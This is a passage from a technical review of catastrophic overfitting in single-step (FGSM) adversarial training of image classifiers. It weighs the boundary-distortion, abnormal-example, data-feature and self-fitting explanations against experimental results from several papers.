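| FGSM-RS | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| Per-image step, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The per-image method prevented the collapse with little extra computation, and distortion stayed at zero. The model's accuracy under seven-step PGD reached nearly 100% on the training images, so its much lower test accuracy probably reflects robust overfitting during the long training run.

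The method also reduces the average perturbation, which could have prevented the collapse by itself. To test this, Kim and colleagues recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and trained another network with FGSM-RS, applying that size to every image. This network collapsed, so matching steps to images must matter. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient length and trained on each group separately. The groups with long gradients collapsed first as the step size increased, which is further evidence that images differ in the step size they can tolerate.

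The method does much worse at larger perturbation budgets. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) reproduces results from *Make Some Noise* in which the method's PGD accuracy was 33.01% at 8/255, 13.11% at 12/255 and 1.88% at 16/255. Clean accuracy stayed above 88% at all three budgets, which suggests that the network trained mostly on weak perturbations. The method also checks points on only one line, so it cannot detect misclassified regions beside that line.

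The direction of the perturbation matters, contrary to Kim and colleagues' stronger claim that the problem is only its length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed FGSM-RS perturbations with a small step, which leaves them closer to the random starting direction, and then stretched them to the length of a full FGSM perturbation. At ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training collapsed, but training with equally long perturbations stretched from a step of 0.75ε ended at 36.4% PGD accuracy.

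*SORA*'s training method also adapts the step size. On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its upper limit for almost the whole run, but robustness did not collapse. The method draws a separate random step for each pixel value, between zero and the adapted step size, so the endpoints still varied. Varying the endpoint may therefore matter more than finding the most damaging step length.

### Collapse without a new boundary

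Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested whether the explanation extends beyond FGSM by training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one step of DeepFool at ε = 8/255. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear and estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the predicted class, so the perturbation's length varies by image. Accuracy against PGD-10 began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a slower collapse than with FGSM.

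The two collapsed networks had different decision boundaries. In the network trained with FGSM, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again at larger steps, as boundary distortion predicts. In the network trained with DeepFool, longer perturbations along the attack direction were always more damaging, and no new boundary had formed there. The attack had failed because its perturbations had become too short. This can happen because DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between two class scores by the size of that gap's gradient, so the boundary seems closer than it is when the network is very steep near the image.

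A collapse can therefore happen without a distorted interval along the attack direction. The failure seems to take that form when the perturbation has a fixed length. In both networks, the gradients became larger, the clean images ended up closer to a decision boundary, and a full DeepFool attack needed more iterations to reach it, a sign that the boundary had become less linear.

Even with FGSM, the interval may appear too late to be the cause. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a run one epoch before its collapse and evaluated it batch by batch. PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero between batches 140 and 392. Over the same batches, accuracy rose at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step, so perturbations along the entire direction had become harmless. Accuracy at 20% started to fall only after batch 392. In a compatible result from Pan, accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to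 86% while PGD-10 still defeated the network.

This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that distortion and vulnerability begin together. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues counted an image if any of 100 points was misclassified, whereas Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli averaged accuracy over all images at three fixed lengths, which could hide narrow intervals of misclassification that occur at different distances in different images. The training attacks also differed, since only one used a random start.

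### Abnormal adversarial examples

Lin and colleagues shift attention from the interval to the endpoint. They call a training example abnormal if the attack lowers its loss:

$$\ell(x+\eta+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)<\ell(x+\eta,\,y;\,\theta),$$

where η is the random start and δ the single step. In the quadratic example, this happens when h exceeds 20. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* had already reported such a reversal in the average loss, but counting individual examples can detect it while the average still looks normal.

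In an FGSM-RS run on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Lin and colleagues found a few abnormal examples before the network collapsed in epoch 9. There were 19 times as many in epoch 9 and 66 times as many in epoch 10. The average drop in their loss grew to 17 times its earlier size in epoch 9 and 43 times that size in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robustness fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples per batch rose from 0 to 70.

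Lin and colleagues infer a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, producing more. They point out that the perturbation's effect on the network's output scores jumped one epoch earlier for abnormal examples than for normal ones. Such a loop would help explain why the collapse is so abrupt. But when they left the abnormal examples out of training, the collapse still happened, only later. Training on abnormal examples therefore speeds up the distortion, but something else must also produce it. They also found abnormal examples in multi-step training, so a few of them do not make a collapse inevitable.

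Their regularizer, AAER, penalizes abnormal examples directly. For n abnormal examples in a batch of m, it adds to the training loss

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,C+\lambda_3\max(V_{\text{abn}}-V_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

C is the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss of the abnormal examples. V is the average squared distance that the attack moves the network's output scores, computed separately for abnormal and normal examples. The λ values set the strength of each part. All these quantities come from passes through the network that training already makes, so the time per epoch rose only from 11.0 to 11.2 seconds. GradAlign took 36.1 seconds per epoch.

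With AAER, FGSM-RS training no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10. PGD accuracy was 32.17% at 12/255, 23.87% at 16/255 and 10.62% at 32/255, whereas with FGSM-RS alone it was zero. But the penalty strengths had to be adjusted for each budget and dataset. *SORA* applied AAER with a single published setting to PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, and reported 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for its own method.

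Lin and colleagues also tested the parts of the penalty separately at 16/255, and the results complicate their explanation. Penalizing the number of abnormal examples, the drop in their loss, or both left PGD accuracy at 0.00%. The number could hardly have worked alone, because a count changes in jumps and gives the optimizer no gradient. But the drop in loss is what defines an abnormal example, and penalizing it did not help either. The term for the output scores gave 9.77% by itself and 23.29% when weighted by the count. This term limits how far a small perturbation can move the network's outputs, which could also keep the loss closer to linear.

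### Overlap with gradient misalignment

Under both explanations, FGSM training should work while the loss is nearly linear, because a linear loss has no peak before the endpoint and its gradient does not change direction. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) confirms this by showing that a network trained with plain FGSM had a distorted interval, while one trained to be locally linear did not. GradAlign's success therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

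The explanations differ on where the damaging perturbations lie. Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss changes by δ₁ + δ₂ + 20(δ₁ − δ₂)². With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves both pixels up and raises the loss by 0.2. The loss is linear along that line, so no distorted interval can form there. But moving one pixel up and the other down raises the loss by 0.8. The gradient changes direction as soon as the two pixels change by different amounts, so gradient alignment can detect this weakness, while a search along the attack direction misses it. Boundary distortion predicts more narrowly that a shorter FGSM step will defeat the collapsed network. That prediction holds for networks well after an FGSM collapse, but not for the DeepFool network or in the batches when robustness first disappears.

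Neither explanation accounts for how often FGSM corrects a network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks classified 84.5% of clean test images correctly and 95.1% of FGSM-attacked ones. When the researchers attacked only the images that the networks already classified correctly and counted the rest as errors, accuracy was 84.4%. The attack therefore did almost no harm to the correctly classified images and corrected about two-thirds of the others. A misclassified interval explains how an attack can overshoot, but not why its endpoint so often falls in the correct class when the network misclassifies the original test image.

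## The data feature explanation

Gradient misalignment and boundary distortion both describe the loss surface of a collapsed network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trace the cause of that surface to features in the training images. Some features, called non-robust, are easy to learn and predict the label well on clean images, but a perturbation within the budget can make them indicate the wrong label. Others withstand such perturbations but are harder to learn.

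*Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the same study, proposes that a network first learns the easy features, then combines them with harder ones to become robust. Combining them makes the loss more curved. If the curvature grows large enough, FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations, and training no longer rewards the network for using the harder features. The network then goes back to the easy ones. On this account, the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network reach a low training loss without the features that made it robust.

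Nobody can list the easy and hard features of a photograph, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added an easy feature of their own design and varied its strength.

### Adding a feature to the images

They replaced each CIFAR-10 image x, with label y, by

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y).$$

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern for class y in which every value is +1 or −1, and β is its strength, in the same units as ε. Setting β = 8/255 raises or lowers every colour value by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, while β = 0 leaves the images unchanged.

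The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took one broad, low-frequency wave for each class and kept only the sign at each pixel, which gives large light and dark areas. Photographs also consist largely of broad variations in brightness, so the patterns overlap with content already in the images.

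This overlap helps determine whether the pattern alone is enough for robust classification. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues analysed a simplified case with two classes, whose patterns are u and −u, where u has length 1. A linear classifier measures how strongly u is present in the image and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Suppose the original image contributes at most γ to this measurement, in either direction. The injected pattern contributes β towards the correct class, and a perturbation of length ε can subtract at most ε. The classifier is therefore robust if

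$$\beta \ge \varepsilon+\gamma .$$

Their proof limits the total length of the perturbation, but the same arithmetic works for a limit on each pixel if γ is the overlap per pixel. If β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the attacker can reduce the pattern's evidence to 2/255 but cannot reverse it. But if the original image contributes 3/255 against the correct class, the total becomes −1/255 and the classifier is wrong. A pattern slightly stronger than the budget can therefore give perfect accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack still depends on the rest of the image.

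### A collapse at intermediate strength

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with plain FGSM for 30 epochs at each combination of β and ε. They used the same ε in training and testing, measured robustness with 50-step PGD from ten starting points, and averaged the results over three random seeds. On unmodified CIFAR-10, networks trained at ε = 4/255 and 6/255 did not collapse.

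With the patterns added, the outcome at these two budgets depended on β. When β was much smaller than ε, the networks were about as robust as those trained on the original images. When β was much larger than ε, they were very robust, because the pattern alone was enough to classify the images. But when β was close to ε, usually slightly above it, PGD accuracy fell to zero. The table shows one example of each outcome at ε = 6/255.

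| Pattern strength β | What the trained network uses | Curvature of the loss | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Mainly the original image | Rises, then levels off | Similar to training without patterns |
| 8/255 | Both at first, then only the pattern | Rises, then shoots up | Collapses to zero |
| 20/255 | Mainly the pattern | Rises little | Almost perfect |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, no networks collapsed, and PGD accuracy followed the same trend as clean accuracy. At 8/255, most networks collapsed, but FGSM training can collapse at that budget without any added patterns.

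Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse by changing only the data, keeping the network, attack and budget fixed. This is stronger evidence about causes than two curves that change together. The result also rules out the idea that any conspicuous artificial pattern disrupts FGSM training, since the strongest patterns did no harm.

They obtained the same three outcomes on SVHN at 4/255 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 5/255. On CIFAR-100 the collapse began with β slightly below ε. They also induced the collapse with an attack that limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. This worked with a limit of 1.5 but not 1.

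Patterns of random signs also caused the collapse. They overlap much less with photographs than broad light and dark areas do, because the contributions of neighbouring pixels tend to cancel. If the collapse depends on overlap, a small amount must be enough when β is only slightly larger than ε.

### What the networks learn

To find out which features each network used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested networks trained at β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. One version had the same patterns as the training images, and another was the original test set, without patterns. In the shuffled version, they swapped the patterns between classes, so that every picture of a cat, for example, might carry the pattern for ships. A network that relies on the pattern will misclassify these images, while one that relies on the picture can still be right.

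| Training | Clean accuracy with injected patterns | On original images | With shuffled patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nearly perfect | Close to chance | Almost zero |
| PGD-10 | High | Above chance, but lower | Above chance |
| FGSM, before the collapse | Similar to PGD-10 | Similar to PGD-10 | Similar to PGD-10 |
| FGSM, after the collapse | High | Falls | Falls |

The network with ordinary training relied almost entirely on the patterns. Its accuracy on the shuffled images was near zero, worse than guessing, because it followed the misleading patterns. The PGD network classified many images correctly without the patterns and did better with them, so it had learned to use both the patterns and the rest of the image.

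FGSM training resembled PGD training for about ten epochs. Then robustness disappeared, accuracy on the original and shuffled images fell, and the network came to resemble an ordinarily trained one. This is the best evidence for the shortcut, because it shows which information the network stopped using. It also gives a reason why single-step training works at first. While FGSM is still a good attack, the network has to learn the harder features to resist it.

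*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses networks trained on structured data that contain both robust and non-robust features. It proves that ordinary training converges to a solution dominated by the non-robust features, whereas adversarial training leads the network to learn the robust ones. Neither result covers a training run that switches from one solution to the other.

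### How combining features could raise curvature

The next claim is that a network has to become less linear to combine the two kinds of feature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that this can be necessary by constructing a dataset with two sources of information. One is a number that lies above a threshold for one class and below it for the other, so a linear classifier can label every clean example correctly. But about half of the examples lie so close to the threshold that a perturbation can push them across it.

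The second source is a string of zeros and ones, and only a hidden subset of them matters. For examples close to the threshold, the label is 1 if this subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. An attacker whose budget is below 0.5 cannot turn a zero into a one, so this rule is robust. For examples far from the threshold, the rule gives the wrong answer. A robust classifier must therefore use the number when it is far from the threshold and the string when it is close.

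Such a classifier cannot be linear. Even with two relevant digits, the rule must output 1 for 01 and 10 but 0 for 00 and 11, and no weighted sum with a single cut-off can do this. With k relevant digits, the rule requires a polynomial of degree k. The construction proves that robustness sometimes requires a more non-linear classifier than clean accuracy does. Experiments are needed to determine whether CIFAR-10 is such a case.

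Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore tracked curvature during training on the images with injected patterns, again at β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how fast the loss gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest. They averaged this value over 100 fixed training images. They estimated it from the difference between gradients at two nearby points, without computing the full Hessian.

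In the first few epochs, curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD training. Under FGSM training, it rose sharply again around epoch 10, as robustness collapsed, and stopped growing when accuracy on the training attack reached its maximum. The FGSM network ended with about 100 times the curvature of the PGD network.

Curvature also rises early in PGD training, so the rise isn't specific to single-step training. But PGD can reach damaging points that exist only because the loss is curved, and training on those points reduces the curvature. FGSM training doesn't directly limit curvature, so it can keep growing until the FGSM attack fails.

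To check whether curvature rose as the networks learned harder features, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each network's last hidden layer to label the original CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's accuracy indicates how much the network has learned about the images themselves, apart from the patterns. With PGD training, accuracy rose throughout and closely followed the curvature. With FGSM training, it rose at the same rate until the collapse, then began to fall.

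However, curvature stayed high after the collapse. If it served only to combine features, it should have fallen once the network stopped using the pictures. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that high curvature now keeps FGSM ineffective, which lets the network maintain a low training loss with the easy features alone. This would make the collapsed state stable. It also suggests why the change is abrupt. As FGSM weakens, training does less to make the network use the hard features or keep its loss smooth, and a less smooth loss weakens FGSM further.

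### Images that do not overlap with the patterns

If the need to combine features drives up curvature, removing that need should prevent the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by making the images orthogonal to the patterns:

$$\tilde{x}^{\perp}=P_{V^{\perp}}(x)+\beta\,v(y).$$

The operator P removes everything in the image that overlaps with any of the class patterns, and the pattern for the correct class is then added as before. This corresponds to γ = 0 in the two-class example. A linear classifier that uses only the patterns is robust whenever β exceeds ε.

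None of the networks trained on these images collapsed at any budget from 2/255 to 8/255. They used the pictures when β was below ε and the patterns when it was above. At β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the setting that had caused a collapse before, curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD training. The linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer had low accuracy on the original images throughout, which confirms that these networks had learned little about the pictures.

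The control shows that an easy, highly predictive pattern does not cause the collapse by itself. The role of overlap is less certain, because the projection that separates the patterns from the pictures also deletes some of the broad variations in brightness from every picture. The results at ε = 8/255 suggest that this deletion matters. Networks trained at that budget with weak patterns relied on the pictures instead of the patterns and did not collapse, whereas FGSM training on intact CIFAR-10 pictures can collapse at the same budget. Deleting the same number of unrelated components while leaving the overlap in place would help to separate the two effects.

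The low curvature is also less surprising given that, in the setting where Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured it, the projection had turned the task into one that a linear classifier can solve robustly. This result fits their claim that curvature grows when a network has to combine features, but it would also follow from any explanation that links curvature to task difficulty.

### From injected patterns to natural images

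The experiments with injected patterns show that a particular structure in the data can cause the collapse, but not that natural images have this structure or that it is responsible when FGSM training collapses on unmodified data.

For a direct comparison, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and found the same two phases. Curvature rose at a very similar rate under FGSM and PGD training in the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM, as did accuracy on the training attack. They conclude that the same mechanism may apply to natural images.

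The curves support the later part of the chain because curvature grows under both kinds of training and only PGD contains it. They provide little evidence for the earlier part because they do not show why curvature grows. Combining easy and hard features would increase curvature, but so would the general tendency of networks to learn more complex functions as training continues. With injected patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could remove or shuffle the easy feature to see what the network had learned. With natural images, they would first have to identify the feature.

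The explanation does fit the effect of the perturbation budget on natural data. A feature that is robust at 4/255 may no longer be robust at 10/255, so with a larger budget the network has to supplement more of its easy features with harder ones. In the injection experiments, a feature much weaker than the budget was harmless, but natural images presumably contain features of many strengths, some of them close to any given budget.

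Clean accuracy partly supports this explanation. If a network loses robustness because it starts relying on easy features, it should classify clean images better after the collapse. Pan saw clean accuracy rise as PGD-10 accuracy fell, and says the training attack then had so little effect that the network was in practice training on clean data. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an FGSM-RS network that collapsed on CIFAR-10 ended with 80.80% clean accuracy, compared with 73.34% for one trained with an extra constraint that prevented the collapse.

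But Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results show that collapsed networks do not regain the accuracy of ordinary ones, especially at large budgets. Keeping the loss curved enough to defeat FGSM might reduce accuracy somewhat, which would explain the gap, but the injection experiments do not test this. In those experiments, clean accuracy was close to 100% after the collapse because the injected pattern perfectly predicted the label.

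Pan's measurements also cast doubt on whether the shortcut lowers the training loss. Pan interpolated linearly from the running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the current weights after the collapse, and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the path and was no lower at the collapsed end, where it should have been lower if the shortcut were an easier way to reduce it. PGD-10 accuracy, however, fell by between 69% and 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that barely affects the training loss.

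This objection is serious, but the comparison may understate the gain. Averaged weights often give a lower loss than the individual sets of weights being averaged, so the starting point was hard to improve on. Pan also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1. This keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier, so a real improvement can look small as a percentage. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under FGSM did decrease during the collapse.

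*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a shortcut, but its authors look for it in the weights. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and examined each convolutional layer. A layer's largest singular values measure how strongly it can amplify its input. After the collapse, these values had nearly tripled in the early layers and changed less in the later ones. Deleting the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers lowered FGSM accuracy by 22%, but PGD accuracy recovered only to 2.65%. Deleting large weights from the later layers had less effect.

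The two accounts are compatible, since a network that exploits an easy feature has to do so through some of its weights. The small recovery is consistent with the network having lost its robust features, because otherwise removing the shortcut should have uncovered them. This is weak evidence, though, because deleting a tenth of the weights in a layer also damages whatever else that layer computes. The experiment does not identify which image feature these weights respond to.

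### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that the features a network loses on natural data may be those shared by several classes, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. Wheels help the network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Under adversarial training with a single correct label per image, a network can eventually lower its training loss further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

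The paper measures this sharing from the network's last layer, which computes the score for class i by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. The list of these products, averaged over attacked test images from class i, forms a vector A_i. If two classes owe their scores to the same features, their vectors point in similar directions. The measure, called class attribution similarity (CAS), adds up the positive cosines over all pairs of different classes:

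$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\!\left(\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\,0\right).$$

Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so CAS is at most 90. In a single-step training run on CIFAR-10, CAS rose until robustness peaked, then fell to 2.1 after the collapse, which is an average cosine of about 0.02 per pair. The paper treats this near-complete forgetting as a mechanism of the collapse.

The low CAS could just as well be a symptom of the lost robustness as its cause. CAS is also low in networks from ordinary training, which never learned to resist attacks. If FGSM stops working for any reason, training becomes more like ordinary training, and CAS should fall. CAS was measured at only three points in the run, which is too few to show whether it or robustness fell first. A low CAS on attacked images also does not prove that the network has forgotten the shared features. A successful attack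 changes the features that the network computes, and the shared ones might still be present when it processes clean images.

Results from multi-step training make it seem even less likely that forgetting alone is enough to cause the loss of robustness. In a run at 8/255, CAS fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. At epoch 10, CAS was 16.7 and robust accuracy was 36.9%. The final network therefore shared far fewer features between classes than the network at epoch 10, but was more robust.

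A direct test would be to preserve these features during single-step training. The paper argues that softer labels do this because they penalize the network less for giving some probability to a related class. But Pan's plain FGSM networks trained with label smoothing still collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same weight, so labels that give more weight to similar classes might preserve more of the shared features.

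The best evidence on timing comes from the experiments with injected patterns, in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used clean images to measure how much the network had learned about the pictures themselves. This measure kept rising until the collapse and fell only afterwards. At least in this setting, the network seems to lose the harder features after FGSM fails.

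## The self-fitting explanation

Whereas the data feature explanation places the shortcut in the training images, *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) places it in the perturbation. FGSM computes each perturbation from the network's own weights and the image's true label, so the perturbation can encode the label and the network can learn to decode it. He, Li and colleagues call this self-fitting. It would directly explain why a collapsed network classifies attacked images better than clean ones. One of their collapsed networks had 75.9% clean accuracy and 99.3% FGSM accuracy, so the attack corrected almost all of the network's mistakes.

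Kurakin and colleagues had explained label leaking similarly in 2016. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassified it after an attack that did not. They believed that a single step with the true label changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to recognize the change. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label. They also retested the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

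### Data-information and self-information

An FGSM-attacked image is the sum of the image x and a perturbation that depends on x, its label y and the network's weights θ. He and colleagues call what comes from x data-information and what comes from θ self-information. They count the label y as part of the self-information, because it determines which weights in the last layer shape the gradient. (In information theory, "self-information" means something else, a measure of how improbable an event is.)

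The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shows how the label gets into the perturbation. Let z_k be the network's score for class k and p_k the probability it gives that class. Then

$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y .$$

The sum is the same for every label, so the label affects only the last term. If an attacker computes the gradient for one image with ten different labels, the results differ only in which class's score gradient the attacker subtracts.

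He et al. use two limiting cases to argue that adversarial training needs perturbations that depend on both the network's weights and the image. A perturbation that depended only on the weights would be the same for every image, and the network might learn to resist only that attack. If the perturbation depended only on the image, the network could at best resist attackers who cannot see its weights.

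The split is exact as a statement about what the perturbation depends on, but it does not divide a given perturbation into two parts or measure how much of each kind of information it contains. The gradient depends jointly on the image and the weights, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information are hard to separate because the network receives them together. To that extent, "information" is a metaphor. Their main experiment varies only the label, so it tests the narrower claim that a collapsed network can recover from a perturbation which label was used to generate it.

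### The random-label test

For each image, He and colleagues draw a label at random from the ten classes and compute an FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct:

$$x_{\text{random}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y_{\text{random}};\theta)\big).$$

They then run the network on the attacked image and count how often it predicts the random label.

If the perturbation had no effect on the network's predictions, they would match the random label about 10% of the time, because the label is unrelated to the image. If FGSM worked as intended, the rate would be lower, since the attack is designed to make the network less likely to predict the label it uses. A rate well above 10% therefore means that the perturbation contains information about the label and that the network uses it to make its prediction.

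He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs and ran the test after each one. The network collapsed in epoch 23 at ε = 8/255 and in epoch 10 at 16/255. After the collapse, the match rate rose above 10% at both budgets, exceeding 90% at 16/255 but reaching only about 40% at 8/255. These figures are for training images, and test images gave similar results. WideResNet-28-10, a deeper and much wider network, collapsed earlier, in epoch 15 at 8/255 and epoch 4 at 16/255, and its match rate also rose quickly.

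At 16/255, the picture hardly affects the collapsed network's prediction. If the attacker perturbs a photograph of a frog using the label "truck", the network will usually classify it as a truck. At 8/255, the effect is weaker but still well above chance. About one random label in ten is the true one, so even if the network classified all of those images correctly, it must have predicted the attacker's wrong label on at least a third of the rest.

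The 40% figure may also understate how often the network can read the label. In the test, the picture and the perturbation indicate different classes, and only cases where the network follows the perturbation are counted. In training, both indicate the same class, so a network can use the label without relying on it enough to override the picture. He et al. suggest that a larger budget puts stronger self-information into the perturbation.

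The timing is harder to reconcile with self-fitting as the cause of the collapse. PGD accuracy disappears suddenly, whereas the match rate climbs gradually as training continues. At 8/255, the network has no robustness even though its predictions match the random label less than half the time. A network can therefore collapse completely while it still relies largely on the picture, and at least some of the label reading develops only afterwards.

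### How a harmful step becomes a helpful one

For one test image and a network trained at 16/255, He and colleagues also computed a perturbation with each of the ten labels and gradually increased the step size. With the correct label, the probability of the correct class first fell and then rose, which agrees with the distorted intervals that Kim and colleagues found. But near the full step, each perturbation computed with one of the other nine labels also led the network to predict the label used to compute it.

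FGSM is designed to cause the initial fall, and the full step can help the network only if the loss curves enough to reverse that fall.

A network with two classes, A and B, and one adjustable pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for A minus the score for B is

$$s(\delta)=d-\delta+200\,\delta^3 ,$$

where d is the evidence from the rest of the picture, and the network predicts A if s is positive. At δ = 0, raising the pixel lowers s. An attack with label A therefore moves the pixel up, and an attack with label B moves it down. Let d = 0. With a step of 0.04, s is about −0.027 after the attack with label A and +0.027 after the attack with label B, so both attacks succeed. With a step of 0.1, the values are +0.1 and −0.1, and the network predicts whichever label the attacker used. If the picture contributes d = 0.15, however, s remains positive after either attack, and the network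 predicts A both times. The perturbation still carries the label, but the picture outweighs it.

A distorted interval alone would not produce this result. If s(δ) = −δ + 20δ², a small step with label A still succeeds, and the full step fails because s is then +0.1. But the full step with label B gives s = +0.3, so the network predicts A again. Testing with both labels therefore distinguishes the two networks, but testing with only the correct label A would not.

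### Channels that respond to the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the loss of linearity in a four-filter network to one noise-sensitive filter, but they could not find a similar filter in deep networks. He et al. looked for one in the first layer of ResNet-18, where the perturbation enters the network. This layer has 64 channels, each of which is the output of one filter after batch normalization and a ReLU. Batch normalization standardizes the channel's values and then rescales them by a learned factor.

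He and colleagues measured how much each channel's output varied across the FGSM-attacked training images, reasoning that a channel with higher variance contains more information. After the collapse at 8/255, a few channels had much higher variance than before, while many others had almost none, a change He and colleagues call channel differentiation. The filters that produced the high-variance channels also had weights that varied widely, which they take as a sign that these filters respond to fine detail, as the noise-sensitive filter in the small network did.

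They then pruned the single channel with the highest variance. The table shows accuracy before and after pruning for networks trained at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before the collapse | 75.2%, changes by 0.4 points | 50.0%, changes by 2.6 points | 41.5%, changes by 0.4 points |
| ResNet-18, after the collapse | 75.9% → 76.3% | 99.3% → 13.0% | 0.1% → 2.3% |
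| WideResNet-28-10, before the collapse | 76.4% → 56.5% | 51.2% → 31.7% | 45.4% → 29.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, after the collapse | 79.2% → 68.8% | 99.5% → 7.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |

In the collapsed ResNet-18, one of the 64 channels accounted for most of the accuracy on FGSM images and almost none of the accuracy on clean ones. This supports the idea that the network handles the two kinds of image differently. Intervening on one channel is also much more precise than deleting a tenth of the weights in five layers, as Lin and colleagues did.

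The separation is less clear in WideResNet-28-10. Pruning the channel from the collapsed network lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points, so the channel also helped to classify clean images. This loss is not surprising, because the first layer has only 16 channels, and removing one from the healthy network lowered clean accuracy by 19.9 points and accuracy under both attacks by similar amounts. But FGSM accuracy in the collapsed network fell by 92.4 points, about nine times as much as clean accuracy, which still suggests considerable specialization. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, object that masking high-variance channels can greatly reduce clean accuracy in ResNet-18 too, and they select channels by how much the attack changes their output.

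Variance is also a doubtful measure of information. Batch normalization gives every channel the same variance before a learned factor rescales it, so high variance largely means that the network amplifies the channel. A strongly amplified channel can carry information about the picture, the perturbation or both. The pruning result, rather than the variance, links the channel in the collapsed ResNet-18 to FGSM images.

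Pruning did not restore robustness to PGD in either collapsed network. Either the networks had already lost their robust features or pruning disrupted them, and the same two explanations are possible for the weight deletions by Lin and colleagues.

He and colleagues then set the pruned channel's weights to zero and continued training. The network quickly regained robustness to PGD, kept it for some epochs and then collapsed again. Pruning had reduced FGSM accuracy to 13.0%, so the attack was again producing damaging examples that the network could learn from. The robustness therefore came from the additional training. The second collapse shows that removing one channel does not remove whatever leads the network to depend on FGSM perturbations.

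The training setup may have exaggerated the role of a single channel. He and colleagues turned off weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at every update, because this made the collapse easier to reproduce. Without it, a few filters can grow large more easily. Lin and colleagues did use weight decay, and their collapsed FGSM-RS network also depended on a minority of its early weights. Deleting small weights from the first five layers had little effect on accuracy under FGSM or PGD, whereas deleting weights at random lowered FGSM accuracy from 26% to 6%. This dependence can therefore occur with weight decay too, but the deletions do not show whether one channel would dominate in a network trained that way.

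### The argument from low clean accuracy

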